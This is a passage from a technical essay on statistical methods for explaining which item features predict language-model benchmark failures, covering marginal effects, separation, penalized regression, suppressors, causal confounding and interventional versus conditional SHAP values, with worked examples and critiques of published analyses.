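In the table above, the differences for the two document types, 23 and 15 percentage points, average to 19, which is also the difference for both types together. Differences in log-odds don't average this way. The average marginal effect uses this property of percentage-point differences. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict every item's failure probability with the feature on and with it off, then averages the differences. For a numeric feature, the analyst multiplies the coefficient by p(1 − p) for each item, where p is that item's predicted failure probability, and averages the results.

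In one of Mood's examples, adding an uncorrelated feature raised a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, while the average marginal effect went from 0.143 to 0.142. The average marginal effect would still change if the two features were correlated, as it should.

Calculating an average marginal effect requires switching the feature within each item. Watson and colleagues plotted the predicted risk for queries that have a feature against that for queries that lack it. The two groups also differ in their other features, so the gap between them is not an average marginal effect.

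However, average marginal effects depend on the failure rate. In Mood's examples, a true coefficient of 1 produced an average marginal effect of about 0.14 when the outcome occurred in 50% of cases and about 0.08 when it occurred in 14%. A strong model will therefore tend to have smaller effects than a weak one even if their coefficients are equal.

Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010) argue in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* that neither average partial effects, which are closely related, nor dividing by the standard deviation of the hidden propensity is suitable for comparing regressions with different features. They keep in the shorter regression the part of the second feature that the first feature can't predict, so both regressions have the same amount of noise.

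Huang (2020), in *Comparing coefficients across logistic regression models*, tried several of these methods on 10,000 simulated cases with a true coefficient of 1. Adding the second feature raised the logistic regression coefficient by 76%, from 0.572 to 1.005. With the method of Karlson and colleagues, the coefficient rose by only 8%, from 0.933 to 1.005. In an ordinary linear regression on the 0/1 outcome, which works directly in probabilities, it also rose by 8%, from 0.117 to 0.126. The two features had a correlation of −0.017 in the sample, so we would expect a small real change. In this case, working in probabilities led to the same conclusion as Karlson's more elaborate method.

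### Separation and too few failures

Sometimes maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a coefficient. In the earlier example, 1% of the benchmark's items contain a stack trace and the model fails all of them. Any finite coefficient for stack traces predicts a failure probability below 100% for those items, so a larger one always fits better. Statisticians call this separation. The software either reports that it didn't converge, as happened with some of the BEAR-Bench regressions, or stops at an arbitrary large value with a very large standard error. In the second case the z-statistic is close to zero, so a feature that predicts failure perfectly can be reported as "not significant".

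Combinations of features can also cause separation, and this becomes likely when failures are rare. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated regressions with only three features and found that a large fraction of the fits were unstable with 100 cases and an event rate of about 1%. The number of failures therefore matters as well as the number of items (or the number of passes, for a very weak model that rarely passes). Moghadasi and Ghaderi's GPT-2 study had far more features than prompts, so an ordinary regression on all the features would almost certainly have separated failures from passes perfectly by chance.

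*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) lists remedies that include collecting more data, exact methods for small samples, and Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty that keeps every coefficient finite. With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half an item to each of the four combinations of feature and outcome. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 items have a stack trace and all fail, while 240 of the other 990 fail. The corrected odds of failure are 10.5/0.5 with a stack trace and 240.5/750.5 without one. The difference in log-odds is about 4.2, which is very large but usable.

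*Please Reach Out* (2026) used this correction in a study of whether language models refer people who disclose mental health problems to professional help. Some models might make no referrals for the mildest prompts, which would cause separation. Each model's regression had 45 parameters for 840 observations. The study tested its coefficients by comparing the fit with and without them, which avoids the misleading z-statistics.

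### Constant features and the DiagnosticIQ regression

A feature that never varies can't have a coefficient of its own. Standardizing it would mean dividing by zero, and without standardization it is indistinguishable from the constant b₀. A published regression by De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, seems at first to include such a feature. Their benchmark has 6,690 multiple-choice questions about which maintenance action to take when a monitoring rule for industrial equipment raises an alarm. They used four features to predict whether Claude Opus 4.6 would answer each question correctly, so a negative coefficient here means that failure is more likely:

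| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connectives (AND, OR, NOT) | +0.851 | 0.067 | 2.34 |
| Arithmetic and comparison operations | −0.627 | 0.056 | 0.53 |
| Length of question | +0.122 | 0.040 | 1.13 |
| Number of answer options | −0.023 | 0.030 | 0.98 |

De Silva and colleagues write that every question in the main benchmark has four options, but also that the number varies in "elimination" questions, which ask for the action that does not fit the rule and make up 22.6% of the total. The finite standard error supports the second description, since a constant column would not have one. But the number of options varies only within a narrow group of questions, so its small coefficient is weak evidence for their suggestion that a ten-option version is harder because of the quality of the wrong answers and not their number.

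De Silva and colleagues interpret the odds ratio of 0.53 as a 47% drop in the odds of a correct answer for each additional operation. But the features seem to have been standardized, in which case the drop is for each standard deviation increase in the number of operations. The constant, b₀, is 1.353, which corresponds to a 79% chance of a correct answer. With standardized features, b₀ describes an average question, so it should be close to the model's actual accuracy, which is 77.8%. With unstandardized features, it would describe a question with no words and no options.

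If the features are standardized, the standard errors also show how much they overlap. By the formula for z, a feature unrelated to the others would have a standard error of about 0.029. The standard error for the number of options is close to that, but the one for logical connectives is more than twice as large, which implies that the other features predict roughly 80% of the variance in connectives. The surprising result that logical complexity helps therefore comes from comparing rules with unusually many connectives for their number of operations, and doesn't show that rules with more connectives are easier overall. De Silva and colleagues suggest that longer logical expressions give the model more structure to work with.

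Finally, the questions come from only 118 rules, and questions from the same rule tend to succeed or fail together. De Silva and colleagues found that intervals for accuracy were 3.2 times wider when they treated the rule as the unit, and about six times wider with a standard correction. If the standard errors in the table were 3.2 times larger, question length would no longer be significant, and if they were six times larger, even the two largest coefficients would be borderline.

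### Ridge and lasso penalties

When features are numerous or strongly correlated, analysts often add a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values. Both require standardized features, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether the analyst measured length in words or characters. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used a ridge penalty to predict failure from 1,059 features of each prompt, far more than an unpenalized regression can usually handle.

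The two penalties treat correlated features differently. Suppose the benchmark includes length in both words and tokens, and the two columns are identical once standardized. Their combined coefficient is 0.8. Ridge splits it evenly because that makes the penalty smaller (0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, compared with 0.8² + 0² = 0.64). The lasso penalty is the same for every split, since 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0 both equal 0.8. If the columns are only nearly identical, the lasso usually keeps whichever fits slightly better and sets the other's coefficient to zero, and a new sample of items can reverse the choice.

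Some software applies a penalty by default. The Python library scikit-learn, for example, uses a ridge penalty with C = 1, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With 400 items, half of them failures, this penalty shrinks the coefficient of an uncorrelated standardized feature by only about 1%, but it halves the estimated difference between the coefficients of two features with a correlation of 0.99.

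Lasso may give a feature a coefficient of zero only because it kept a near-duplicate that predicts failure about equally well. This makes little difference for flagging risky inputs, but it can mislead readers about which features matter.

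## Why do the two measures disagree when features are correlated?

When longer prompts tend to need more reasoning steps, the effect size for length includes part of the effect of steps, but the regression coefficient for length doesn't. If the features are normally distributed, an analyst can calculate the coefficients from the effect sizes and correlations alone.

### Calculating coefficients from effect sizes

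The argument from Bayes' rule that gave a slope of d for a single feature also works for several. Suppose the features follow a multivariate normal distribution among failed items and another among passed items, with different means but the same standard deviations and correlations. The squares and products of features then cancel, so the log-odds are again linear. With every feature in within-group standard deviations, the coefficients are

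β = R⁻¹d,

where d is the list of univariate effect sizes (in the Cohen's d version), R is the matrix of correlations between features within the outcome groups, and R⁻¹ is its inverse. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same formula in unstandardized form for linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates two groups optimally under these assumptions.

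For two features A and B with correlation r, it becomes

β_A = (d_A − r·d_B) / (1 − r²)

β_B = (d_B − r·d_A) / (1 − r²).

Solving for the effect sizes gives d_A = β_A + r·β_B, so the effect size of A is its own coefficient plus B's coefficient multiplied by their correlation. With more features, the numerator in the coefficient formula becomes the feature's effect size minus what the other features jointly predict for it, and the r² in the denominator becomes the R² from predicting that feature with all the others.

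Real features are often skewed counts or yes-or-no columns, so the formula is only approximate. Comparing R⁻¹d with the fitted coefficients is still useful, because a large gap suggests that the features are far from normal, that their spread differs between failed and passed items, or that the software applied a penalty.

### Sign reversal in the running example

In the running example, d is 0.5 for reasoning steps and 0.4 for prompt length. The coefficients depend on the correlation between them:

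| Correlation | Coefficient for steps | Coefficient for length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | −0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient for length is negative because failed prompts are slightly shorter than expected for the number of steps they need. With standard deviations of 2 steps and 100 words, prompts with one more step are typically 45 words longer. Failed prompts average one more step than passed ones but only 40 more words, so the regression associates extra length with success among prompts with the same number of steps.

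The five-word shortfall is small, but the coefficient describes a 100-word difference between prompts with the same number of steps. These prompts vary much less in length than prompts overall, with a standard deviation of about 44 words instead of 100. Dividing the difference of −0.05 by 1 − r², or 0.19, gives a coefficient of −0.26.

The coefficient for length changes sign once the correlation exceeds d_B/d_A, which is 0.8 here. Steps have the larger effect size, so their coefficient stays positive at every positive correlation, but it falls to 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5 and returns to 0.50 at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient for steps equals their effect size, while the coefficient for length is zero even though its effect size is not. Agreement on one feature therefore doesn't show that the features are nearly uncorrelated.

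A negative correlation has the opposite effect. If long prompts tend to need fewer steps, each feature partly masks the other's relation to failure, and both coefficients are larger than the effect sizes.

A feature can also have a large coefficient but improve prediction only slightly. Under the normal model, steps alone predict failure with a ROC-AUC of 0.638. Adding length when its correlation with steps is 0.9 raises the ROC-AUC only to 0.642, so an evaluator who only wants to flag failures could leave length out.

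### Correlation within the outcome groups

The r in these formulas is the correlation within the failed items and within the passed items, not over the whole table. In the earlier example, figures and document type were uncorrelated over the whole table, yet adding document type raised the coefficient for figures from 0.8 to 1.0. If r were the overall correlation, the formula would predict no change.

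In that example, figures appear on 65% of failed business pages and 55% of failed scientific pages. A page that fails without one source of difficulty is more likely to have the other. Among passed pages, the shares are 41% and 31%. Having figures and being scientific are therefore negatively correlated within both groups, so the coefficients are larger than the univariate slopes.

The difference is small for moderate effects. If steps and length were uncorrelated over all items and half the items failed, their within-group correlation would be −0.05, and the coefficients would be 0.52 and 0.43 instead of 0.50 and 0.40.

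### Suppressors

In the eight invented rows, prompt length has an effect size of 0. But among the four items that need six steps, the one short prompt failed, while only one of the three long prompts did. This example illustrates a suppressor, which is a feature that is unrelated to failure on its own but becomes related to it once another feature is held fixed.

Suppose that d is 0.5 for steps and 0 for length, and that steps and length have a correlation of 0.6. The coefficients are then 0.78 for steps and −0.47 for length. This could happen if someone estimated the step counts and overestimated them for wordy prompts. Length would be unrelated to failure, but it would indicate how inflated each count is, and the regression would use it to subtract the inflation. The corrected count separates failed from passed items by 0.625 standard deviations instead of 0.5. In this case, adding words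 to a prompt would not make failure less likely, despite the negative coefficient.

Haufe and colleagues give a similar example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel differs between two experimental conditions and the second doesn't, but noise makes the channels correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. They conclude that non-zero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. The sign of a weight can be as misleading as its size.

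Some of that doubling comes from the units. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights for any two-feature problem of this kind. The suppressor's weight equals the other feature's weight times −r times the ratio of their standard deviations. After standardization the ratio is 1, so the suppressor's coefficient can't be larger in magnitude than the other feature's. In the brain example it would be about 0.77 times as large. With three or more features this limit no longer holds, because one suppressor can correct several noisy features at once.

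A lasso penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the best prediction may require the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues instead propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. For the normal model this turns β back into d, and they prove that for linear discriminant analysis the result is proportional to the difference between the group means. Applying this correction to an unpenalized logistic regression therefore roughly reproduces the univariate effect sizes, so the result doesn't independently confirm them.

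Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should count as important. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the outcome by itself. They imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can predict the disease from the marker more accurately if it also includes the patient's sex, but a clinician who sees a large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

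This rule is sensible for listing properties that accompany failure, but too strict for prediction. In the example with inflated step counts, including length raises the ROC-AUC from 0.638 to 0.671. The coefficient for length also correctly describes items with equal step counts, and is misleading only when read as a statement about long prompts in general. Replacing the coefficients with SHAP values doesn't remove the ambiguity, since *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

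The same arithmetic can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a relation appears, disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses an example in which half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated patients. When sex is added to the regression, the treatment has a non-zero coefficient because sex is related to both treatment and death.

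### Changed meaning and lost precision

The effect sizes and correlations so far have been exact, so none of the disagreement came from sampling error. For length, the coefficient of −0.26 is correct when comparing prompts with equal step counts, and the effect size of 0.4 is correct when comparing all prompts.

Correlation also makes coefficients less precise. It multiplies the variance of each estimate by about 1/(1 − r²), called the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so confidence intervals are about 2.3 times as wide. These are approximate 95% intervals for the coefficient of length when half the items fail:

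| Items | Correlation 0 (true value 0.40) | Correlation 0.9 (true value −0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.71 to 0.19 |
| 4,000 | 0.34 to 0.46 | −0.41 to −0.12 |
| 40,000 | 0.38 to 0.42 | −0.31 to −0.22 |

With 400 items and a correlation of 0.9, about one sample in eight would give length a positive coefficient. A larger sample fixes this instability, but the interval narrows around −0.26, not 0.40. An analyst who blames a reversed sign on "collinearity" should therefore check the interval. If it excludes zero, the reversal is probably a real feature of the data, although it may still have no causal meaning.

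The loss of precision affects the separate coefficients much more than their sum. In the sample of 400, the interval for steps runs from 0.29 to 1.19. The sum of the two coefficients is the change in log-odds when both features rise by one standard deviation, and its interval is 0.27 to 0.67. The data show fairly clearly that long, many-step prompts fail more often, but not how much of the increase to attribute to length and how much to steps.

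An evaluator who can write new items should include short prompts with many steps and long prompts with few, to break the correlation between length and step count. When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, it takes roughly 2,100 items to estimate the coefficients as precisely as 400 items would if the features were uncorrelated. Breaking the correlation would change the effect sizes, because each would no longer include part of the other feature's effect, but the coefficients would stay the same if the logistic model is right.

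### Confounders, mediators and duplicates

Which measure is right for the effect of reasoning steps depends on why length and steps are correlated, which can't be determined from the table of items. For example, if the correlation is 0.5, the effect size for steps is 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.40. The difference of 0.10 is the correlation times the coefficient for length (0.5 × 0.20).

Length could be a confounder, meaning it affects both steps and failure. Long source documents might lead question writers to combine more passages and also make the relevant passage harder to find. In that case, the 0.10 is due to length, and the coefficient of 0.40 is the better estimate of how steps affect failure.

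Length could also be a mediator, meaning that steps affect failure partly through length. In the shopping problem that Cui and colleagues edited, for instance, the extra step added six words. If those words cause some failures, those failures are a consequence of adding the step. The total effect of steps is then about 0.50, of which 0.40 is direct and 0.10 passes through length. Holding length fixed would wrongly remove the 0.10.

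Finally, the two features could be near-duplicates, like word count and token count. Suppose their effect sizes are 0.50 and 0.49 and their correlation is 0.99. The coefficients are then 0.75 and −0.25, which could be misread as evidence that words cause failures and tokens prevent them. The univariate effect sizes are more informative here, as long as they are counted as one finding. A better regression would include only one of the two features, or their average.

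These splits are approximate, partly because odds ratios are non-collapsible. Even a correct causal diagram is not enough if another cause of both steps and failure is missing from the table.

### The Table 2 fallacy

A regression with many features usually contains several of these relations at once. In epidemiology papers, the second table often lists adjusted odds ratios for both the exposure under study and the variables used for adjustment. Westreich and Greenland (2013) coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading all these odds ratios as the same kind of effect.

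Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the risk of infection, and that all three affect stroke. The coefficient for HIV then represents the total effect of infection on stroke. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or infection.

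A failure analysis can have the same structure. Suppose scientific documents lead to questions with more steps, more steps lead to longer prompts, and all three properties affect failure. In a regression on all three, only the coefficient for length is a total effect. Document type may rank last only because the regression holds fixed the number of steps and the prompt length, through which it acts. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* points out that a direct effect can even have the opposite sign to the total effect.

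An unrecorded property makes this worse. Westreich and Greenland add a variable that affects only smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains valid because adjusting for smoking blocks the new variable's connection to infection, but the coefficients for smoking and age are now confounded. In the failure analysis, the unrecorded property could be an obscure topic, which adds steps and also causes failures directly. Among questions with the same number of steps, those about business documents would have obscure topics more often, because something other than the document type must have added the steps. The comparison between document types would then be biased even if document type and obscurity were unrelated overall.

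Westreich and Greenland suggest either labelling direct effects as such or using a separate regression for each variable. In the failure analysis, the regression for length would include all three features, the one for steps would include steps and document type, and the one for document type would include only document type. The univariate comparison therefore gives the total effect of document type, which the full regression does not.

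Interpreting the logistic regression coefficients as causal effects requires the analyst to decide which features can affect which others. An analyst who can't defend those decisions can still report the coefficients as associations with the other features held fixed, but shouldn't present their ranking as a ranking of causes.

### The two-step shortcut in METR's messiness analysis

Some analysts adjust for a feature in two steps instead of fitting a multiple regression. They predict the outcome from feature A, then regress the prediction errors (the residuals) on feature B. Freckleton (2002) criticized this practice in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*.

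The error is easy to calculate for linear regression. Suppose the outcome y and both features are standardized, r_yA and r_yB are the features' correlations with y, and r is their correlation with each other. Regressing y on A alone leaves y − r_yA·A, and the slope of this remainder on B is r_yB − r·r_yA. B's coefficient in the joint regression is that slope divided by 1 − r², so the shortcut yields only (1 − r²) times the joint coefficient. At r = 0.9, it would shrink a coefficient of −0.26 to −0.05.

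The shortcut fails because the part that A can predict has been removed from the outcome but not from B. Also removing the part of B that A can predict gives exactly the joint coefficient. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *FEMA-Long*, a paper on large genetic datasets, uses to avoid refitting a full regression for every genetic variant.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used a version of the shortcut in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted to know whether AI agents do worse on "messy" tasks than task length, measured as the time a skilled human needs, would suggest. They scored each task on 16 yes-or-no properties, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and added up the scores. The average total was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

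For each task, they subtracted the success rate predicted from its length from the observed rate, then regressed the difference on the task's messiness score. The slope was −0.081, so each additional messy property was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower relative to the length-based prediction. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in these differences (R² = 0.251), not in success itself.

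Kwa and colleagues report that messier tasks tend to be longer, but they did not remove the length-related part of the messiness score. They do not give the correlation in the text. If everything were linear, the joint slope would be about −0.11 for a correlation of 0.5 and −0.16 for a correlation of 0.7. In that case, METR's figure would understate the association between messiness and failure at a given task length.

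The correction is not exact, because the first step was not a linear regression on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues predicted success with a logistic curve for each model. They describe fitting these curves to all 170 tasks, including 66 that take a human 30 seconds or less, but they report the messiness slope for a set of longer tasks called HCAST. They also mention a jump in success rates between the very short tasks and the rest. If the curves are systematically too high or too low for long tasks, that error could bias the messiness slope in either direction. A joint regression on the HCAST tasks would be a better test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, links to public analysis code.

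The choice of properties could also exaggerate the slope. Kwa and colleagues chose properties they expected to make tasks harder for AI agents, and they acknowledge that this may make messiness look more harmful to current models than it is.

Even a joint regression would not settle the causal question. Messy details may be part of why a task takes a human so long. If so, holding task length fixed would remove some of the effect of messiness, just as holding prompt length fixed removes some of the effect of an added step.

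## What do SHAP values add to the regression?

A SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could enter the failure predictor. For a logistic regression, the usual version of SHAP repeats the coefficients in a different form. SHAP is more useful when the failure predictor has no coefficients, as with an ensemble of decision trees.

### The Shapley formula

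Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of players who cooperate in a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies the formula to predictive models. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one item and the average prediction.

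The formula needs a value function, v(S), which is the failure predictor's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins the features already known. The first is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, so

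φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

The eight invented rows are enough to work through an example by hand. Suppose the failure predictor is a small decision tree that uses only steps and length, and outputs the failure rate in the table for each combination of the two. That rate is 0% for prompts with two steps, 100% for short prompts with six steps, and 33% for long prompts with six steps. Item 7 has six steps and is long (300 words), so the tree predicts 33%. The average prediction over all eight rows is 25%.

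The simplest way to handle an unknown feature is to draw its value from the whole table. If we know only that item 7 has six steps, its length is equally likely to be 100 or 300 words, so the average output is (100% + 33%) / 2, or 67%. If we know only that it has 300 words, the average output is (0% + 33%) / 2, or 17%.

| Order | Change when steps enter | Change when length enters |
|---|---|---|
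| Steps first | 25% to 67% (+41.7 points) | 67% to 33% (−33.3 points) |
| Length first | 17% to 33% (+16.7 points) | 25% to 17% (−8.3 points) |
| Average (SHAP value) | +29.2 points | −20.8 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 8.3 points, which is the difference between item 7's prediction and the average. This property, called additivity or local accuracy, holds for every item and every failure predictor.

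Shapley's formula is the only one with this property and three others: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal credit, a feature that never changes v gets none, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each. These guarantees take v as given, so they don't determine how to fill in the unknown features, and that choice matters a great deal.

The number of sets doubles with each feature. The nine features in BEAR-Bench form 512 sets, while the 90 in *Beyond Resolution Rates* form about 10²⁷. Software therefore samples a small fraction of the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of predictor.

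### SHAP values of a logistic regression

For a logistic regression, no sampling is needed. Write the log-odds of failure as b₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, and fill in each unknown feature by drawing it independently of the known ones, as in the calculation above. This version is called interventional SHAP. On average, an unknown feature k then contributes β_k times its mean. When feature j becomes known, its contribution changes from β_j × mean_j to β_j × x_j, and nothing else in the equation changes. The difference is the same whichever features were already known, so averaging over orders has no effect:

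φ_j = β_j (x_j − mean_j).

Lundberg and Lee derived this by assuming that the features are independent, but the proof requires only that the unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones, even if the two are correlated in the data. Lundberg and Lee also give the starting value as b₀, which is correct only when every feature has a mean of zero. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the general starting value, which is the average prediction, b₀ + Σβ_k × mean_k.

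When steps and length are uncorrelated in the running example, an item one standard deviation above the mean on both has SHAP values equal to the coefficients, 0.5 and 0.4. Adding them to the baseline log-odds of −1.10 gives the item's log-odds, −0.20. If the software computes SHAP values for the predicted probability instead of the log-odds, they no longer equal the coefficients, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting probability.

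A feature's SHAP values average to zero over all items, since values above and below the mean cancel. Rankings therefore use the mean absolute SHAP value, which here is

|β_j| × the average distance of feature j from its mean.

A standardized coefficient multiplies β_j by the standard deviation instead. The two measures therefore differ only by the ratio of the average distance to the standard deviation, which depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. The ratio is 0.80 for a normal distribution. For a yes-or-no feature that a share q of items have, it is 2√(q(1 − q)). For a property that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of failure, this gives:

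| Share of items with the property | Standardized coefficient | Ratio | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Mean absolute SHAP therefore ranks rare properties even lower than standardized coefficients do. The individual values are more informative. At 0.5% prevalence, each item with the property has a SHAP value of 0.995 and each item without it has −0.005, so a plot of all the values would show a few items far to the right of the rest.

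The ratio can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that prompt length is normally distributed and has a standardized coefficient of 0.50, and that half the items contain a figure, a property with a standardized coefficient of 0.45. Length has the larger coefficient, but the presence of a figure has the larger mean absolute SHAP value (0.45 against 0.40). The evaluator learns nothing new about the language model from this reversal, because both rankings come from the same fitted equation.

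### Conditional SHAP in the running example

Conditional SHAP instead fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. If steps and length have a correlation of 0.9 and we know that a prompt has six steps, its length is probably well above average too.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model with two standardized features and correlation r. It can be rearranged using the earlier result that a feature's effect size equals its own coefficient plus r times the other's:

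φ_A = ½ d_A x_A + ½ β_A (x_A − r x_B).

The first half is the univariate effect size times the feature's value, which is what steps contribute if they enter first. The second half is the regression coefficient times the part of the step count that length can't predict, which is what steps contribute if they enter last. With two features, conditional SHAP is thus an average of the two measures the evaluator already has. (This ignores the small difference between correlations within the outcome groups and over all items.)

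When the correlation between steps and length is 0.9, the interventional SHAP values for a prompt one standard deviation above the mean on both features again equal the coefficients, 0.74 for steps and −0.26 for length. The conditional SHAP values are 0.29 and 0.19. Both pairs add up to the same log-odds, about 0.47 above average, but length lowers the predicted risk under interventional SHAP and raises it under conditional SHAP.

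| Correlation | Coefficients (steps, length) | Mean absolute interventional SHAP | Mean absolute conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.74, −0.26 | 0.59, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.15 |

Length has a correlation of 0.8 with step count but a coefficient of zero, so the failure predictor doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP still attributes part of the prediction to length, because a long prompt is more likely to have a high step count, which the predictor does use.

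### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to crediting a feature that the model doesn't use. In their example, two binary features always have the same value, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature a quarter, even though changing the second would never change the output. Interventional SHAP gives the first feature a half and the second nothing. They argue that an explanation should describe how setting the model's inputs changes its output. An analyst can enter any combination of length and step count, however correlated the two are in real prompts, so SHAP should draw the unknown inputs independently of the known ones.

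Aas and colleagues instead argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction when only the features in S are known, using all the information those features carry about the others. They warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

Rozenfeld sides with Janzing and colleagues and explains the conditional version in causal terms. With two features, adding steps first treats steps as a cause of length, which for the prompt above gives 0.50 to steps and −0.03 to length. Adding length first treats length as a cause of steps and gives 0.07 to steps and 0.40 to length. Conditional SHAP averages the two orders, although they can't both be causally right. An evaluator who knows that extra steps make prompts longer would have reason to use only the first order.

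In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They fitted a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their averages one by one, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is almost guaranteed for a logistic regression, because setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value. The test also measures only the change in the prediction, and applicants who change a feature may improve their score without becoming more likely to repay.

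Chen and colleagues' second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes at each position in the list. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, which may be the wrong one, and conditional SHAP gives the others some credit. Fitting an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, spread the credit similarly without conditional SHAP.

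When the word and token counts are identical, as in the earlier example, interventional SHAP divides credit between them in the same way that the penalty divided the coefficient. Ridge divides it evenly, while the lasso can give it all to one column. Conditional SHAP gives the two columns equal credit in both cases, because it depends only on the predictions for items that can occur.

An evaluator usually cares about the language model's failures rather than the failure predictor. Conditional SHAP can help list the properties that carry information about failure, but it can't show whether length matters among prompts with the same number of steps, because it mixes that comparison with the univariate one. It is also harder to compute, since the analyst has to estimate how every set of features varies with every other, a difficulty that *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional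 Shapley Values* (2023) examines. For a logistic regression, reporting the effect sizes and coefficients is simpler and keeps the two comparisons separate.

### What boosted trees can reveal

SHAP adds more when the failure predictor isn't linear. A common choice is boosted trees, which sum many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They can represent thresholds, curves and interactions, but they have no coefficients.

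Suppose prompts are split equally into short, medium and long, and a language model fails on 50% of the short ones, 18% of the medium ones and 50% of the long ones. Length then has a univariate effect size of zero and a logistic regression coefficient of zero. In log-odds, the three failure rates are 0, −1.5 and 0, with an average of −0.5. A tree model that learned these rates would give length a SHAP value of +0.5 for short and long prompts and −1.0 for medium ones. The mean absolute SHAP value of length would be 0.67, and a plot of SHAP value against length would be U-shaped.

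SHAP values can also reveal interactions between features. Suppose that a prompt one standard deviation longer than average has log-odds of failure 0.5 higher if it is in English and 0.5 lower if it is in Russian, and that the languages are equally common and unrelated to length. Neither feature has any effect on average, so both regression coefficients are zero. On the tree model, the SHAP values for length and language would each be +0.25 for the long English prompt and −0.25 for the long Russian one, because the formula divides the joint effect equally. Plotting the SHAP values for length separately by language would show a rising line for English and a falling line for Russian. The mean absolute value would show only that length matters, not how.

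A logistic regression with only these two columns can't show this, because its SHAP value for length doesn't depend on the language. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) gives this limitation as one reason linear and tree models can produce different SHAP rankings even when their predictions agree.

The improvement comes from the trees, though, not from SHAP. A logistic regression could represent similar patterns if it included a squared term for length, or the product of length and language, but the analyst would have to think of those terms first. Trees can learn these patterns without them. Because trees can also fit noise, a curve in a SHAP plot deserves attention mainly when the trees predict new items better than the regression does.

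### TreeSHAP and prompts that never occur

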